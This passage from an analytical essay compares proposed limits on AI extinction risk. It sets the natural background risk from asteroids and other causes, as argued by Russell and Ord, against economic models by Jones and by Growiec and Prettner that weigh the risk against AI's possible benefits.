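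Natural risk already exceeds Tonn's limit of 1 in 10²⁰ a year. Kent gives the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth as about 1 in 100 million a year, which is a trillion times higher. The limit therefore makes sense only for risk that people add. Even then, it amounts to one expected death in about 12 billion years, and nobody could show that a powerful new technology met it.

Kent considered the complaint that limits like these are utopian and would stop all progress. He answered that regulators already hold some risks to 1 in a million, and that physicists could almost certainly have tightened their bounds substantially with more research before the RHIC collider started. This is a good argument for requiring more work before a dangerous step, but it doesn't show that anyone could reach 1 in 10²⁰.

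### Stuart Russell's comparison with asteroids

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, suggests a much looser limit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says* quotes his pre-trial testimony from December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He said that the risk of extinction from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25%, and said that the figures from Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and other leading experts were "all in this range". Hinton's and Amodei's published estimates range from 10% to 25%.

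Russell's limit is strict for an AI company but lenient by the standards of industrial safety. With 8 billion people alive, it allows 80 expected deaths a year, 8,000 times what HSE's line allows.

An estimate of 10% is 10 million times Russell's limit, and 25% is 25 million times. But these comparisons, like the opening example, set a yearly rate against probabilities with no time period. Evan Hubinger's estimate allows a fairer comparison because it has a time period. His figure of over 10% within ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is still about a million times Russell's limit.

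The gap remains large even with much lower estimates. The 2022 forecasting tournament's figure of about 3% this century is roughly 0.04% a year, or 40,000 times Russell's limit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted forecasts about engineered pandemics in the same way. Once such pathogens have become possible, the yearly extinction risk was 0.00016% based on skilled general forecasters' estimates and 0.023% based on specialists' estimates. Those are about 160 and 23,000 times Russell's limit, so AI would not be the only technology to exceed it.

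Spreading the risk evenly may also be too lenient on AI developers. If nearly all of Hubinger's 10% fell in the year when AI overtook human experts, that year's risk would again be 10 million times the limit.

The benchmark is uncertain too, because asteroids are only one natural danger. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that all natural causes together bring extinction or irrecoverable collapse at 1 in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He reasoned that humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 1% per century. At that risk, the chance of surviving so long would have been about 2 in a billion. Ord's figure is about 1 in a million a year, a hundred times Russell's limit. Using it as the benchmark cuts the gap for Hubinger's estimate to a factor of 10,000. With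 the tournament's low estimate, the gap is still a factor of about 400.

Russell's conclusion that the experts' estimates far exceed the natural background is therefore robust. His claim about what humanity would accept has weaker support. Kent describes a 1959 interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. The figure caused no public controversy, although it allowed a single wartime project 300 times the risk that Russell would allow in a year. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, thought that Compton had made the figure up. Kent rejected a similar comparison between the risks from colliders and asteroids, so he would find Russell's benchmark too loose.

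### Economists who accept a much higher risk

Unlike asteroids, advanced AI might make people far richer and healthier, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that greater benefits can justify looser limits. They describe how maritime regulators used company revenue as a measure of benefit, calculated how much of it had to accompany each expected death in aviation, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would leave out much of what AI might provide, such as scientific discoveries, so some economists compare the risk directly with people's wellbeing.

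In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times their yearly consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value staying alive more, and society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

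How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, and society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should run the AI for 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

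If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year, which is 1.7 million times Russell's limit. Someone who accepted both Jones's assumptions and Hubinger's estimate would start using the AI. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of using AI with a one-time risk when society adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking under different assumptions about what AI achieves.

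| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because it raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

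These cutoffs are probabilities for one decision, so they are easier to compare with the lifetime risk of a release than a yearly limit is. The model in the running example, with a lifetime risk of 0.63%, would pass even the strictest cutoff, 1.9%, although it exceeds HSE's extended line by a factor of billions. However, Jones's cutoff covers the whole adoption of AI and all its benefits. Three releases like the developer's, with independent chances of misalignment, would have a combined risk of almost 1.9% but bring only part of the benefits.

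The model also compares AI now with no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. With a coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, adding a one-year delay to the model shows that waiting is worthwhile if it cuts a one-time risk of 1% to about 0.8%. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting would mean more deaths, so the year would have to cut the risk to below 0.4%. A society could therefore consider AI worth a 4.9% risk and still have good reason to postpone it.

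Jones's break-even rate is about 13 billion times HSE's extended limit, although both use a slope of −1. The difference comes from Jones's estimate of the benefits, which HSE's limit does not weigh. With a slope of −1, the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, and Jones's model treats them as equal. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs.

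Concern for future generations can also lead to very different limits. Tonn's criteria, which reflect this concern, give 1 in 10²⁰. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cutoffs for unlimited consumption fall from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise to about 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The 91% figure assumes that only AI can provide those longer lives. If ordinary medicine would provide them a century later, rushing would gain a century of longer lives and put all the later ones at risk.

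The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares futures with and without AI that can do all human work. They think it realistic to assume that wellbeing has a ceiling. In that case, they find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up such AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. The promised wealth outweighs the danger only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

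Growiec and Prettner also question the coefficient on which all these results depend. Economists estimate it from individual behavior, such as how people spread their spending over time, which may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should run. People can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children, which is impossible with extinction. They cite research on evolution suggesting that humans should be more averse to dangers that strike everyone together than to equal dangers that strike people separately.

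People would also disagree about the right limit. In Jones's model, the poor gain most from growth, so they would accept more risk than the rich. But Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble.
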